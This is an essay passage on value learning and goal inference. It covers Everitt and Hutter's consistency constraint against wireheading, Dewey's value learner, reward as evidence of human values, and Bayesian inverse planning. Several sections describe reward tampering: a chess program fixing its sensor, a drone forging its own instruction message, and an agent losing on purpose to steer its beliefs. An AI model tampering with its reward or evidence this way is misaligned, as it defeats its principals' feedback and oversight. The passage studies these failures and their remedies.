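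The rules of the information desk matter too. If visitors could ask only one question at a time, the clerks could keep one notebook per answer and never need a shared concept. Demski finds it hard to justify the rules about tags and multiple questions except by their results. The theory also leaves out the work of computing an answer once the clerks have fetched the notebooks.

The theorem covers only the questions that two agents have in common. This is a serious limitation for agents with different goals, because their goals affect which questions they need to answer. For example, a delivery driver and a geologist could each condense their own questions about the same mountain perfectly and end up with different concepts.

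### When the match is only approximate

Some sets of variables have no good condensation. Suppose someone flips two fair coins, and a lamp lights up if they match. Any two of these three variables determine the third, so any two have the same entropy as all three, two bits. In a perfect condensation, a latent that contributed to only one variable would therefore have to add no bits. Each variable alone has an entropy of one bit, so the latents that contribute only to the other two must add one bit. The same is true for all three pairs, so the total is at least three bits. But the three variables together have only two bits of entropy, so a perfect condensation is impossible. Demski notes that in some cases even an approximate condensation is impossible.

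In other cases, good latents exist but don't match one to one. Eisenstat gives the example of a picture of a tree, with one latent for its overall shape and another for the details of a branch. If the branch is tiny, an agent can work out the tree's shape without looking at the branch. If the branch makes up a large part of the tree, the latents are harder to separate, and two agents may divide the information between the latents differently.

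A random walk, in which a walker steps left or right at random every second, shows the difficulty more precisely. One agent summarises the walk by recording the walker's position at a moment near the middle of the walk, then near the middle of each half, and so on. Another agent does the same at slightly different moments. Each position in one summary is fairly predictable from a few positions in the other, but no single position matches it. Eisenstat asks whether this is the best possible result for the random walk, and whether it extends to physical systems with structure at every scale.

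An agent might be able to carry a goal over to a new world model without a one-to-one match between old and new variables. If a few of the new variables nearly determine the old variable that the goal depends on, the agent can calculate its utility from those. It would still have to find them. Eisenstat's theory provides a test for a good system of latents but no algorithm for constructing one.

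## Learning goals from reward

Even an agent with the right variables has to learn how much each outcome is worth. Ana could use her customer's ratings to learn how much the customer minded a late parcel. She could try to get the highest ratings possible, or she could treat each rating as evidence of what the customer wants and try to provide that. If the customer leaves a phone unlocked, a driver who wants high ratings should enter five stars herself, but this wouldn't help a driver who wants to satisfy the customer.

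Reinforcement learning takes the first approach, since it defines an agent whose goal is to get as much reward as it can. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, objected that this goal does not match human goals, and proposed an agent that takes the second approach. Dewey's value learner starts with a prior over utility functions, and its designers only have to specify what counts as evidence about the right one. It scores an action a by

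EU(a) = Σ P(h | a) × P(u | h) × u(h), summed over all futures h and all utility functions u

Here h is a complete history of the agent's actions and observations. The agent judges each future by the beliefs about utility that it would hold if that future happened.

*Value learners and wireheading*, a post on LessWrong, illustrates the rule with a drone that can deliver a sandwich to someone's work or home. Suppose the drone thinks the two places are equally likely to be right, and that delivering to the right one is worth 1 and to the wrong one 0. Flying straight to either place is then worth 0.5. Asking first would tell the drone which place is right, so if asking reduces the value by 0.1, that option is worth 0.9. But suppose the drone believes every message it receives and can send itself one that says "home". It would then be certain that home was right, so forging the message and flying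 there is worth 1.

### Rewards that an agent can fake

An agent wireheads when it takes control of its own reward signal. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a chess program that gets a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent program will try to win. A more intelligent one may realise that it can make its sensor report 1 whatever happens on the board.

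One remedy is to give the program a utility function over positions on the board, so that a false report doesn't increase its utility. Someone then has to write that function in terms of the program's internal representation of the world. This is hard if the representation is a neural network that nobody can interpret, and harder still if the goal is something like human happiness. Everitt and Hutter wanted an agent that people could train by reward but whose goal would be about the board.

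In their model, the agent takes one action, which leads to a state s. A principal, the person or program whose goals the agent should serve, has a utility function that the agent does not know. The principal observes the state and gives it a true reward equal to the state's utility. The agent sees only the reward r that its sensor reports, which may differ from the true reward if the agent's action has changed the sensor.

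The agent has two sets of beliefs:

- B covers states and reported rewards. B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability that the sensor then reports r.
- C covers utility functions. C(u) is the prior probability that u is the principal's utility function.

A utility function u predicts a reward of exactly u(s) in state s. The probability of a reward under C, written C(r | s), is therefore the total prior weight of the functions that give s a utility of r. After a reward r, the posterior is

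C(u | s, r) = C(u) / C(r | s) if u(s) = r, and 0 otherwise

The agent rules out every utility function that predicted a different reward, just as Solomonoff induction rules out programs that predicted different data. It applies the formula to the reported reward because it never sees the true one.

### Why value learning alone changes nothing

The obvious next step is to choose the action with the highest expected utility under this posterior:

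V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) × u(s), summed over all s, r and u

Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent that does this behaves exactly like a reward maximiser. After a reward r, every utility function that remains gives the state a utility of r, so their average is r too. Replacing the sum over u by r leaves

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × r

which is simply the expected reported reward. The agent is trying to maximise the principal's utility, but it can choose the evidence about what that utility is.

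Their worked example has two possible positions and two possible utility functions:

| | Prior | Neutral position | Lost position |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁: the principal wants the agent to avoid losing | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂: the principal wants the agent to lose | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The agent can bring about either position and can alter its sensor in any way. Suppose it loses on purpose and fixes the sensor at 1. Only u₂ gives the lost position a utility of 1, so the posterior for u₂ rises to 1 and the agent values its plan at 1. The neutral position is worth 0 under both functions. The agent therefore chooses to lose, although it initially thought the principal probably wanted the opposite.

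In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) had already studied when an agent that is learning values has a motive to influence which values it learns. Everitt and Hutter point out that the problem also affects agents that learn goals by watching people, since those agents could tamper with what they see.

### The consistency constraint

Everitt and Hutter's solution uses the fact that the agent has two predictions for every reward. B(r | s) is the probability that the sensor will report r, and C(r | s) is the probability that the principal really gives s a utility of r. They assume that the two agree whenever the sensor is honest. They then allow the agent to take an action only if

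B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to

If the agent loses on purpose and fixes the sensor at 1, B assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, but C assigns it only 1/3, so the constraint rules this plan out.

It also changes how the agent values the actions that remain. The posterior the agent expects to have for a utility function u, averaged over the rewards it might see, is

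Σ B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) = C(u), summed over all r

because B(r | s) cancels the C(r | s) in the denominator of the posterior. The agent can't expect any permitted action to shift its beliefs about u in a particular direction. Armstrong proposed a closely related principle, the conservation of expected ethics. The agent can still learn, because any particular reward may change its beliefs a great deal. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge: the decision to look is no evidence of milk, but seeing milk is.

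With the average posterior replaced by the prior, the value of a permitted action becomes

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s), summed over all s and u

The reported reward has disappeared from the formula, so the agent has nothing to gain by changing it. In the chess example:

| Plan | Value without the constraint | Value with the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral position, honest sensor | 0 | 0 |
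| Lost position, honest sensor | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Lost position, sensor fixed at 1 | 1 | not allowed |

Losing honestly is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the constrained agent prefers the neutral position. Its designers only needed to compare two probabilities. They did not have to list the ways of tampering with a sensor, or work out from the agent's internal state whether it had tampered with one.

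An agent programmed with the last formula, without the constraint, would never learn anything from its rewards if it used the same C(u) at every step. If it updated C(u) after each reward instead, it would pursue a different average of the utility functions at every step, and its present self would have a reason to prevent the updates. Everitt and Hutter's agent avoids this conflict because it already judges each outcome by the beliefs it will have after the reward.

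### What the constraint lets through

Under the theorem, the agent has no incentive to tamper, but some tampering can still satisfy the constraint. Everitt and Hutter say that in the chess example the agent could fix the sensor at 0, or make it swap 1 and −1. By their own definition, these changes satisfy the constraint only in the neutral position, where the reward is 0 anyway. In the lost position, the swap would raise the probability of a reported 1 from 1/3 to 2/3, so B would no longer match C.

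But if the two utility functions had equal priors, the swap would satisfy the constraint even in the lost position, because each reward would have a probability of 1/2 with or without the swap. The agent would draw the wrong conclusion from every reward. It would have no reason to make the swap, since the plan has the same value either way. Everitt and Hutter also assume that sensors stay accurate unless an agent deliberately interferes with them. This assumption is reasonable for elaborate tampering, but less so for a fault or for interference by someone else.

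The toy model used to test the theory had 20 states. Each state combined one of five situations with one of four sensors: one that reported the reward accurately, one that reversed its sign, one that always reported −3 and one that always reported 3. The possible rewards were the whole numbers from −3 to 3, and there were ten possible utility functions. The agents could go straight to any state.

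The reward maximiser always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at 3. The constrained agent chose only from permitted states, and under most settings all of these had accurate sensors. Even the sensor that reversed the sign usually failed the test, because the prior was not symmetrical. The experiment confirms the algebra for an agent that already knew the effect of every action, but it is no evidence about how the constraint would work in an agent that had to learn B from experience.

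The constrained agent in this experiment also had to work out C. Model-based reinforcement learners usually have something like B, so Everitt and Hutter extracted C from it, using states where they knew the sensor was accurate. In the chess example, the lost position would be enough if the sensor were accurate there. If B assigns probability 1/3 to a reward of 1 in that position, then C(u₂) must be 1/3, because only u₂ predicts that reward. The neutral position would not help, because both functions predict 0. In the toy model, two well-chosen states were enough to recover the prior over all ten functions.

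The proof covers an agent that acts once and receives one reward. Everitt and Hutter left sequences of actions for later work.

### How people learn what they value

Wentworth and Lorell argue in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* that some people use reward in much the same way to learn about themselves. They start from ordinary remarks, such as someone saying they thought they wanted a thing but found it disappointing when they got it. The speaker is reporting a mistaken belief about their own values. A system that only adapts to rewards might change its behaviour in the same way, but it would not need any beliefs about its values.

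This raises the question of where the evidence comes from, because facts about the world do not by themselves determine how it should be. Wentworth and Lorell propose that the brain treats its own reward signals as the evidence. The same world model can then contain beliefs about values and beliefs about everything else. Like Dewey's agent, the person makes decisions by averaging over their uncertainty about their values, just as they do with facts.

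In their example, a person tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, and concludes from the pleasant taste that escamoles are good. When someone explains that they are ant larvae, the person feels disgust and lowers their estimate of the dish. Someone else then says that escamoles are very healthy, and the estimate rises without any new reward, because the person already values health. Finally, the person reflects that the thought of putting any insect in their mouth disgusts them, so the disgust may be weak evidence of what they value. They partly reverse the earlier reduction.

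The last step works like Ana's reasoning about whether ice or a landslide had closed the pass. A small network represents it:

real dislike → disgust ← hardwired aversion

Suppose two independent causes each have a probability of 0.5, and either one is enough to produce disgust. Disgust then has a probability of 0.75, because it is absent only when both causes are absent.

| What the person knows | Probability of real dislike |
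|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.5 |
| They feel disgust | 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.67 |
| They feel disgust and have the aversion | 0.5 |
| They feel disgust and don't have the aversion | 1 |

Learning about the aversion returns the probability of real dislike to 0.5, because the aversion would have produced disgust anyway. This effect is called explaining away. The reversal is only partial if the causes are less reliable. For example, if each cause, when present, independently produces disgust 80% of the time, disgust raises that probability to 0.69, and learning about the aversion lowers it to 0.55.

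Lorell applies the same reasoning to a person who enjoys hurting others but does not want to. If the person is confident that this pleasure is hardwired, the pleasure is weaker evidence that they value the pain they cause.

### Explaining away a faked reward

Explaining away offers another way to stop the chess program from cheating. Everitt and Hutter's posterior has no variable for the condition of the sensor, so the agent treats every reward as though the principal's utility function had produced it. If we add that variable, a sensor fixed at 1 reports 1 under both utility functions, so the probabilities stay at 2/3 and 1/3. Losing with a fixed sensor is then worth −1/3, the same as losing honestly.

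Everitt and Hutter considered this design but feared that it would usually be too hard to specify how every possible state of the world affects the sensor. Their constraint was meant to make this unnecessary. People manage with a partial list of other causes of reward, such as drugs, illness and a dislike of insects. Wentworth and Lorell say that an internal representation of our values lets us avoid wireheading. The chess example suggests that the representation is not enough, since the unconstrained program represents utility functions explicitly and cheats anyway. An agent also needs to recognise when something else has caused a reward.

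### Values as a compression of reward

One commenter on *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* denied that people discover their values. In the commenter's view, people who try something and find it disappointing learn about the thing, not about their values. If they stop caring about something they cared about as teenagers, their values have changed, much as wine changes when it matures in a barrel. To answer this objection, Wentworth and Lorell need to explain what beliefs about values are about.

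*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* answers this with the example of a television that shows a computer-generated object called a squirgle. No such object exists, but viewers can notice a scratch on it and predict that the scratch will still be there when that side next comes into view. The squirgle is a thing to the extent that "many pictures of one object" is a shorter description of the images than a list of unrelated pictures.

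Similarly, a person's values are real to the extent that a consistent set of values compactly describes the rewards their brain receives. Wentworth and Lorell accept that whether such a description exists is an empirical question. If none were much shorter than the raw list of rewards, a sceptic who denied that the person had values would be right.

The criterion also separates a change in values from a change in beliefs about them. If one set of values best describes the early rewards and another best describes the later ones, the person's values have changed. Wentworth and Lorell give ageing and pregnancy as examples, since both alter the body's rewards for a long time. If a single set fits the whole record and the person has only just noticed part of it, their beliefs have changed. For example, someone may think they would do almost anything for power, then find that they hate the idea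 of stepping on other people to get it. If they would always have hated that idea, their earlier belief about their values was wrong.

Salt-starved rats are a harder case because they like very salty water, which rats normally find unpleasant. Suppose a rat tastes salt 40 times and its reaction changes once. To describe this as a change of values, we must record when it happened, which takes about 5.3 bits because there are 39 possible times. If the reaction changes eight times, recording the times takes about 26 bits. A rule that the rat always values a steady level of salt takes the same number of bits however often the reaction changes, provided the description already tracks the rat's salt level. After enough changes, the rule is shorter than the list of times, so the rat's values have stayed the same.

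The two descriptions may differ by only a few bits after one change, so the answer could depend on the choice of universal machine, which Wentworth and Lorell do not specify. Their criterion is most useful for long records with a clear pattern.

They treat unreliable rewards similarly. If half the screen suddenly turns blue, a viewer will conclude that the television is faulty, not that the squirgle has turned half blue, because televisions often fail this way. Likewise, a person who feels a rush from a drug can conclude that the drug is interfering with their rewards.

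### Byrnes's objections

Steve Byrnes, a researcher who models the human brain as a kind of reinforcement learner, agrees that desires shift as people learn and think, but he doubts that desires converge on a fact about what people value. Saying that people learn about their values implies that there is such a fact and that their beliefs are getting closer to it.

Wentworth and Lorell reply that they are describing how the brain models the world, and that this model could be wrong. They compare the brain to their agent that believes it lives in the Game of Life, which will go on learning about patterns on a grid that does not exist. The comparison defends their psychological claim but leaves open whether people's values exist, a question they try to settle with the compression criterion.

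Byrnes's main objection to the criterion is that a person who says a drug has hijacked their rewards may only be reporting another feeling, not the result of an inference about which rewards to trust. Some people call the rush an interference with their rewards, but others say that they love the drug and want more. Byrnes thinks this depends on whether the thought of oneself taking the drug feels good or bad. People describe the craving as an intrusion from outside if that thought feels bad, perhaps for social reasons, and as something they want if it feels good. Byrnes also gives the example of an allergy pill that makes someone so tired that they give up on their plans for the day. At some point they stop regarding the tiredness as a side effect and just want to sleep.

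The reply is that the two accounts are mostly compatible. A person's world model includes the person, so it can assign one value to the drug and another to being someone who takes it. This explains the mixed feelings, but it doesn't determine which rewards are misleading.

Another commenter argued that, with no real squirgle behind the screen, we can call the blue half either a fault or part of the picture. Similarly, one person may see pornography as exploiting their reward system, while another may see the pleasure as an expression of what they value. Both descriptions fit all the rewards, and the commenter could not see how any evidence would decide between them.

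Wentworth and Lorell accept that the evidence may leave some uncertainty about an agent's values, but regard this as normal for a latent variable. Even someone who knew the speed of every particle in a gas would be slightly unsure of its temperature, if temperature is the parameter of the probability distribution that the speeds came from. When two people get similar rewards and still disagree about their values, it is because their priors differ.

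In the temperature example, the remaining uncertainty about the gas is tiny, so two people with different priors will nearly agree. Explaining away can be a bigger problem, because it can leave a disagreement as large as it was at the start. Suppose Ana and Ben both know that they have the aversion to insects, and that it always produces disgust. Ana's prior for really disliking escamoles is 0.5 and Ben's is 0.9. However often they feel disgust, their probabilities will stay at 0.5 and 0.9. To change them, they would need other evidence, such as how they feel about a dish that tastes the same but contains no insects.

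Another challenge was a thought experiment about a person who loses all reward signals and receives a device that can program new ones. The person would probably use their old values to choose the new rewards, which suggests that values do not depend on rewards. In reply, Wentworth and Lorell's side compared the brain to a messaging service that stores messages in a database and keeps copies in a faster store. Engineers can restore the database from the copies if it fails, but in normal operation the database is still the authoritative record of the messages. A mind that had never had any values or rewards would have no reason to program one set over another.

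### Solomonoff priors over utility functions

Wentworth and Lorell describe value reinforcement learning as an idealised version of their model for minds that use Solomonoff induction. But in 2016 Everitt and Hutter only asked whether B and C could both be Solomonoff-style priors, one over computable environments and one over computable utility functions, and left the question open.

The constraint requires B and C to agree exactly, but B's probabilities come from programs that predict the sensor, while C's come from programs that assign utilities to states. These definitions don't guarantee that B and C give a reward the same probability, even when the sensor is accurate. If they differed slightly in every state, the agent would have no permitted actions.

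Everitt and Hutter also left open how much an approximate match would weaken the result. Their proof suggests an answer for a single choice. Without the constraint, the agent values a state at its expected reported reward. If the rule lets B differ from C by moving at most 5% of the probability from one reward to another, tampering can raise that value by at most 5% of the difference between the lowest and highest rewards. In the chess example, this would raise the value of losing by at most 0.1, from −0.33 to −0.23, which is still below the value of the neutral position. Small gains could add up over a long series of choices.

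A prior over all computable utility functions would also include some under which tampering is desirable. One sets each state's utility equal to whatever the sensor reports. No reward can rule this function out, because it fits every reward, whether or not the sensor has been tampered with. Everitt and Hutter hope that it might have too little prior weight to matter, but that is far from certain under a simplicity prior, because its description may be short. They also suggest restricting C to functions that apply the same small calculation to every part of the state and add up the results. Since the sensor is a small part of the world, tampering with it would then change the total very little. The restriction suits a principal who cares about all parts of the world roughly equally.

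Even the definition of a utility function becomes less clear for an agent like AIXI. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from rewards to utilities over whole histories. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history. One interpretation is that the probability they leave unassigned is the agent's chance of dying, and whoever defines the utility function has to decide how much utility to give a history that breaks off.

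### The choice of reward space

Someone also has to choose the set of possible rewards. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, calls this a free variable of the theory and examines what happens if every reward must be 0 or 1. Replacing a reward of 0.7 with a 70% chance of 1, and otherwise 0, keeps the expected reward at that step the same.

Catt proves that a suitable conversion preserves the value of every history exactly if past rewards affect neither what happens next nor the agent's choices. The first condition holds in most standard reinforcement learning models, but fails in environments where the size of a reward carries information about the future. In Catt's counterexample, the first reward is 0, ½ or 1, and the average reward from then on is 1, ⅔ or ⅓ respectively. An agent that remembers only one bit for the first reward cannot distinguish all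 three cases, so it must give two of them the same value.

Sending a reward as several bits in a row avoids losing information, but the agent may then add up the bits as if each were a separate reward. It would then value 011 above 100, because 011 contains more 1s, even though 100 is the larger binary number. Catt corrects this by making each later bit of a reward count half as much as the one before.

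Despite the counterexample, Catt finds that a Bayesian agent can learn just as well in the long run with binary rewards. A mixture over environments with binary rewards still dominates every environment in its class, so its predictions converge as usual. These results concern agents that maximise reward. For an agent that uses reward as evidence, the choice of reward space also affects how fast it learns.

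Suppose Ana's customer can rate a delivery by the valley road with any number from 0 to 1. An impatient customer would give it 0.4 and a patient one 0.8, so Ana can tell from a single rating which kind of customer she has. Now suppose the customer can only give a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the probability of a thumbs up is 0.4 for an impatient customer and 0.8 for a patient one. Each thumbs up then doubles the odds that the customer is patient, and each thumbs down divides them by three. Starting from even odds, Ana would need about 14 ratings from a patient customer to become 99% sure that the customer is patient.

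A small reward space also makes it harder to extract C from B. Everitt and Hutter's lower bound on the number of trusted states is the number of utility functions divided by the number of rewards. For the ten functions in their experiment, the bound is two with seven rewards and five with two rewards. With two rewards, though, the true minimum is generally nine. The prior has nine unknown probabilities, because the tenth follows from the other nine, and each trusted state gives only one equation, because the probabilities of its two rewards must add up to one.

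## Inferring goals from behaviour when the possible goals are listed

A customer who never leaves ratings still gives Ana some evidence by driving, though a trip through the valley on a frosty morning could come from patience or from a fear of ice. To weigh these explanations, Ana needs a model of how the customer's choices come about. The usual one is a small network:

situation → beliefs → action ← goal

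An observer sees the agent's situation and action, and treats its beliefs and goal as latent variables. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) sketches a fuller model in which beliefs also depend on what the agent can see and what it knows about the world, and goals depend on its general preferences. Planning goes from beliefs and a goal to an action. Inverse planning uses the action to infer the beliefs and goal that led to it, and needs a list of possible goals to do so.

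### Noisy rationality

If Ana assumed that the customer always took the best road, a single slip would rule out the customer's true goal for good. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume only that better actions are more likely:

P(a | s, R) = exp(α × Q(s, a, R)) / Z(s, R)

Here R is a reward function, which gives a number to each state, and Q(s, a, R) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. Z is the sum of the exponentials over all the actions available in s, so the probabilities add up to one. The number α measures how reliable the agent is. At α = 0 it acts at random, and at a very high α it nearly always takes the best action. After k actions the posterior is

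P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × … × P(aₖ | sₖ, R)

The likelihoods multiply because Ramachandran and Amir assume that the agent's way of choosing stays the same throughout, with no exploring or learning.

Suppose the customer is either impatient or patient, and Ana thinks the two equally likely. The customer has seen the frost and gives ice a probability of 0.5, so the pass is worth 5 to either kind of customer. With α = 1, one trip through the valley changes Ana's beliefs as follows:

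| | Impatient | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value of the pass | 5 | 5 |
| Value of the valley | 4 | 8 |
| Probability of taking the valley | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Posterior after a valley trip | 0.22 | 0.78 |

With α = 0.2, the posterior for a patient customer would be only 0.59.

The result also depends on what the customer believes. If the customer gives ice a probability of 0.8, the pass is worth only 2, and both kinds of customer will usually take the valley. The trip then raises Ana's probability that the customer is patient only to 0.53. If she thinks the customer's two possible beliefs are equally likely, that probability becomes 0.63, and her probability that the customer expects ice rises from 0.5 to 0.61.

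Z has to stay in the formula because it differs between reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir treat it as a constant and drop it when they draw samples from the posterior. In Ana's case, dropping it would make the probability that the customer is patient 0.98 after a valley trip and 0.5 after a trip over the pass, so she could never conclude from the choice of road that the customer was impatient. With Z included, a trip over the pass lowers the probability of patience to 0.06.

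Ramachandran and Amir's set of goals is much larger than Ana's, because it contains every way of giving each state a reward within fixed limits. They suggest a uniform prior for an observer who knows nothing, a prior peaked at zero if most states hardly matter, and one with peaks at both ends of the scale if a few states are goals and the rest are not. An observer who wants to act on the agent's behalf can average the reward functions, weighting each by its posterior probability. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the best policy for this average also minimises the expected loss from not knowing the true rewards. With a probability of 0.78 for patience, the valley is worth about 7.1 to Ana when she next drives for the customer, compared with 5 for the pass.

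In simulations with 10 to 1,000 states, the method recovered rewards more accurately than an algorithm from 2000 that returned a single reward function. In adventure games, a prior that linked the rewards of neighbouring states did better than priors that treated each state separately. The agents in the main simulations were imperfect but were trying to maximise reward, so these simulations were a fairly easy test of the assumption of noisy rationality.

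### How people read a path

Baker and colleagues tested whether people infer goals in a similar way. In their first experiment, 16 people watched animations of a dot moving across a 17-by-9 grid with three marked goals, A, B and C. A wall, sometimes with a gap in it, blocked part of the grid. Each animation paused partway along the dot's path, and participants rated how likely each goal was. The instructions described the dots as intelligent aliens, each heading for one of the goals.

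Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with four models. All four assume noisy planning, but each has a different prior over goals:

- M1: the alien has one goal and keeps it.
- M2: the goal may change after any move, with a fixed probability.
- M3: the alien may have a place to visit on the way to its final goal.
- H: the goal can change freely after every move, so only the latest move counts.

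The cases with a gap in the wall were the most revealing. When the dot went around the wall instead of taking the shorter route to B through the gap, participants thought B was an unlikely goal. If the dot then turned towards B, they changed their minds at once. M2 reproduces both judgements. H does not reproduce the first because it gives no weight to the detour once it is over, and M1 does not reproduce the second because it gives the detour as much weight as the turn.

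In the second experiment, 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw an alien reach its goal one or more times, then predicted its route from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model and the average human judgement:

| Task | M1 | M2 | M3 | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the current goal | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
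| Judge an earlier goal | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Predict a new route | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

No single prior best matches people's judgements in all three experiments. Baker and colleagues suggest that people infer which kind of goal to consider as well as the goal itself. To check this, they calculated the marginal likelihood of all the paths in each experiment under each prior. M2 had the highest marginal likelihood in the first two experiments and M3 in the third, and these were also the priors that best matched people's judgements in those experiments. In the third experiment, the natural logarithm of the marginal likelihood was −236.5 for M3 and −294.3 for M2.

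Three matches out of three are encouraging, but three is a small number. The first experiment barely separates M2 from the much simpler H, because the two differ only on a few deliberately ambiguous paths. Participants also knew from the start that they were watching an agent, and in the first two experiments they could see its possible goals on the screen.

### Agents and devices

An observer often doesn't know whether a system has goals. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, treat this as another hypothesis to test. They call a system a device if the observer describes it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if the observer describes it by a goal it pursues. Their examples come from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A falling stone is better described as a device, because Newton's laws predict its curved path and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A thermostat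 is about equally easy to describe either way. A neural network that plays go purely by reacting to the board has a much shorter description as an agent ("it wants to win") than as a device, which takes an enormous list of numbers.

Their prior gives half its weight to devices and half to agents, so Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

where M_d is the probability of the actions averaged over all the devices, and M_g is the same average over all the agents.

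The test world is a walled grid with four coloured balloons, where a triangle moves up, down, left or right. If the triangle is a device, its move depends on the kind of cell in front of it and its last move. These give 24 contexts and so 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) deterministic rules. Devices can also make errors. With a uniform prior over the probabilities of the four moves, each context contributes the same factor as a row of a table in Cooper and Herskovits's formula. For example, a context in which the triangle makes the same move all six times contributes 3! × 6! / 9! = 1/84.

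If the triangle is an agent, it knows the map and its goal is one of the four balloons, each with a prior probability of 1/4. At each step it takes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, where ε has a uniform prior from 0 to 1. If it takes the only best move at every one of T steps, averaging over ε gives the path a probability of 1/(T + 1). For 20 steps that is 1/21, whereas random moves would produce the same path with probability about one in a trillion.

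Orseau and colleagues report the negative natural logarithm of each average, so a lower figure means a better explanation. The difference between the two figures gives the odds:

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for a device |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
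| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for a device |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for a device |

The posterior given for the wall-follower implies odds of only about 31 million to 1, which does not match the paper's likelihoods, but the discrepancy does not change the conclusion.

The clumsy trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of agency than the direct trip to the magenta one, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and a rule that responds only to the cell ahead would rarely get there. Reaching it is stronger evidence for agency than the wasted steps are against it.

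A model that picks each move with probability 1/4 scores 1.386 per step. Over 100 random steps it scores 138.6, better than either of the two hypotheses. Neither hypothesis explains the random triangle's moves, and the prior has no third option, so the odds of 12 to 1 don't mean that the triangle looks like a device. For the circling triangle, random guessing would score 34.7, so the four goals predict its path worse than random guessing does.

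The wall-follower is a less convincing case. Orseau and colleagues think a simple rule such as "when there is a wall in front, turn right" is a more appealing description of the triangle than saying it wants to avoid walls, though they admit the latter is tempting. However, avoiding walls was not one of the four goals, so their calculation did not compare these two descriptions. If the list had included that goal, the result might have been close, as with the thermostat.

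### The switching prior

In another test, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. No single goal fits the whole path. The device average scores 64.49 and the agent average 92.14, so the odds are about a trillion to 1 in favour of a device.

Orseau and colleagues then let the agent change goals, as in M2. The difference is that their probability of a switch falls over time. At step t, the agent keeps its goal with probability t/(t + 1) and otherwise draws a new one. The probability of keeping the same goal throughout is therefore

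1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × t/(t + 1) = 1/(t + 1)

so an agent that never switches pays little for the extra flexibility, at most ln 51 = 3.9 after 50 steps. A switch at step 20 to a particular one of the four goals costs about ln 21 + ln 4 = 4.4.

With this prior, the agent average for the same path improves from 92.14 to 30.30, and the odds are now about 700 trillion to 1 in favour of an agent. The path, the devices and the equal split between devices and agents are unchanged. To cancel the effect by changing that split, an observer would have to start with odds of about 700 trillion to 1 against an agent. In this example, the contents of the list of agents matter far more than the weight given to the whole list.

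Orseau and colleagues define agency relative to the observer, so they would expect a different prior to give a different answer. Still, two reasonable observers who both start at even odds on whether the triangle has goals could become almost certain of opposite answers.

### When the list leaves something out

Before Orseau and colleagues added switching, their list lacked the right explanation, and Bayes' rule gave nearly all the probability to a wrong one. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the Alignment Forum, describe similar failures when an observer has a wrong model of what an agent can do, what it knows or what it plans. In one of their examples, someone walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes people know everything relevant will conclude that the person wanted a walk rather than a drink.

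More data can make such an error worse. Suppose the customer is impatient, gives ice a probability of 0.8, and so takes the valley on 88% of frosty mornings, but Ana's model fixes the customer's belief at 0.5. If Ana starts from even odds and sees nine trips through the valley and one over the pass, her model gives odds of about 5,700 to 1 that the customer is patient. With the belief set to 0.8, the same ten trips would give odds of about 16 to 1 that the customer is impatient.

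Leaving a bias out of the model has a similar effect. Steinhardt and Evans simulated two observers watching Alice put off writing a paper. She has nine days, and working on it lowers her utility by 1 unit. A rational agent would do the work on the first day or never. The first observer assumes Alice is noisily rational, and after six days of waiting is very confident that the paper is worth less to her than the effort. When she finally does the work on the last possible day, this observer attributes the whole sequence to noise, and the estimate of the paper's value returns to roughly where it began. The second observer allows that Alice may give too much weight to the present, and never becomes confident that she doesn't care about the paper.

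Noise also made up for a missing goal in the maze experiments. In the first one, M1 matched people best when Baker and colleagues set its reliability, the equivalent of α, to 0.5, while M2 did best at 2. M1 allows only fixed goals, so it has to treat every change of mind as an error. A model may therefore estimate that an agent is very erratic because its list of goals is too short, though some agents really are erratic.

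Long-term plans are harder to detect. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. An observer who thinks the person enjoys boring tasks, and gives the boring task a probability of 0.99 every day, will predict the first 99 days correctly. Another observer knows the real goal but has small errors in their model of the plan. If this second observer gives each day's action a probability below about 0.946, their marginal likelihood will be lower and Bayes' rule will favour the wrong goal.

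One objection is that the details of real behaviour would reveal the plan, since people study differently for an exam than for pleasure. Steinhardt and Evans think this is reasonable but not certain, because a more accurate model of the mechanism does not always predict better. They point out that linguists describe sentences as trees, yet models that treated a sentence as a chain of words were better at predicting the next word.

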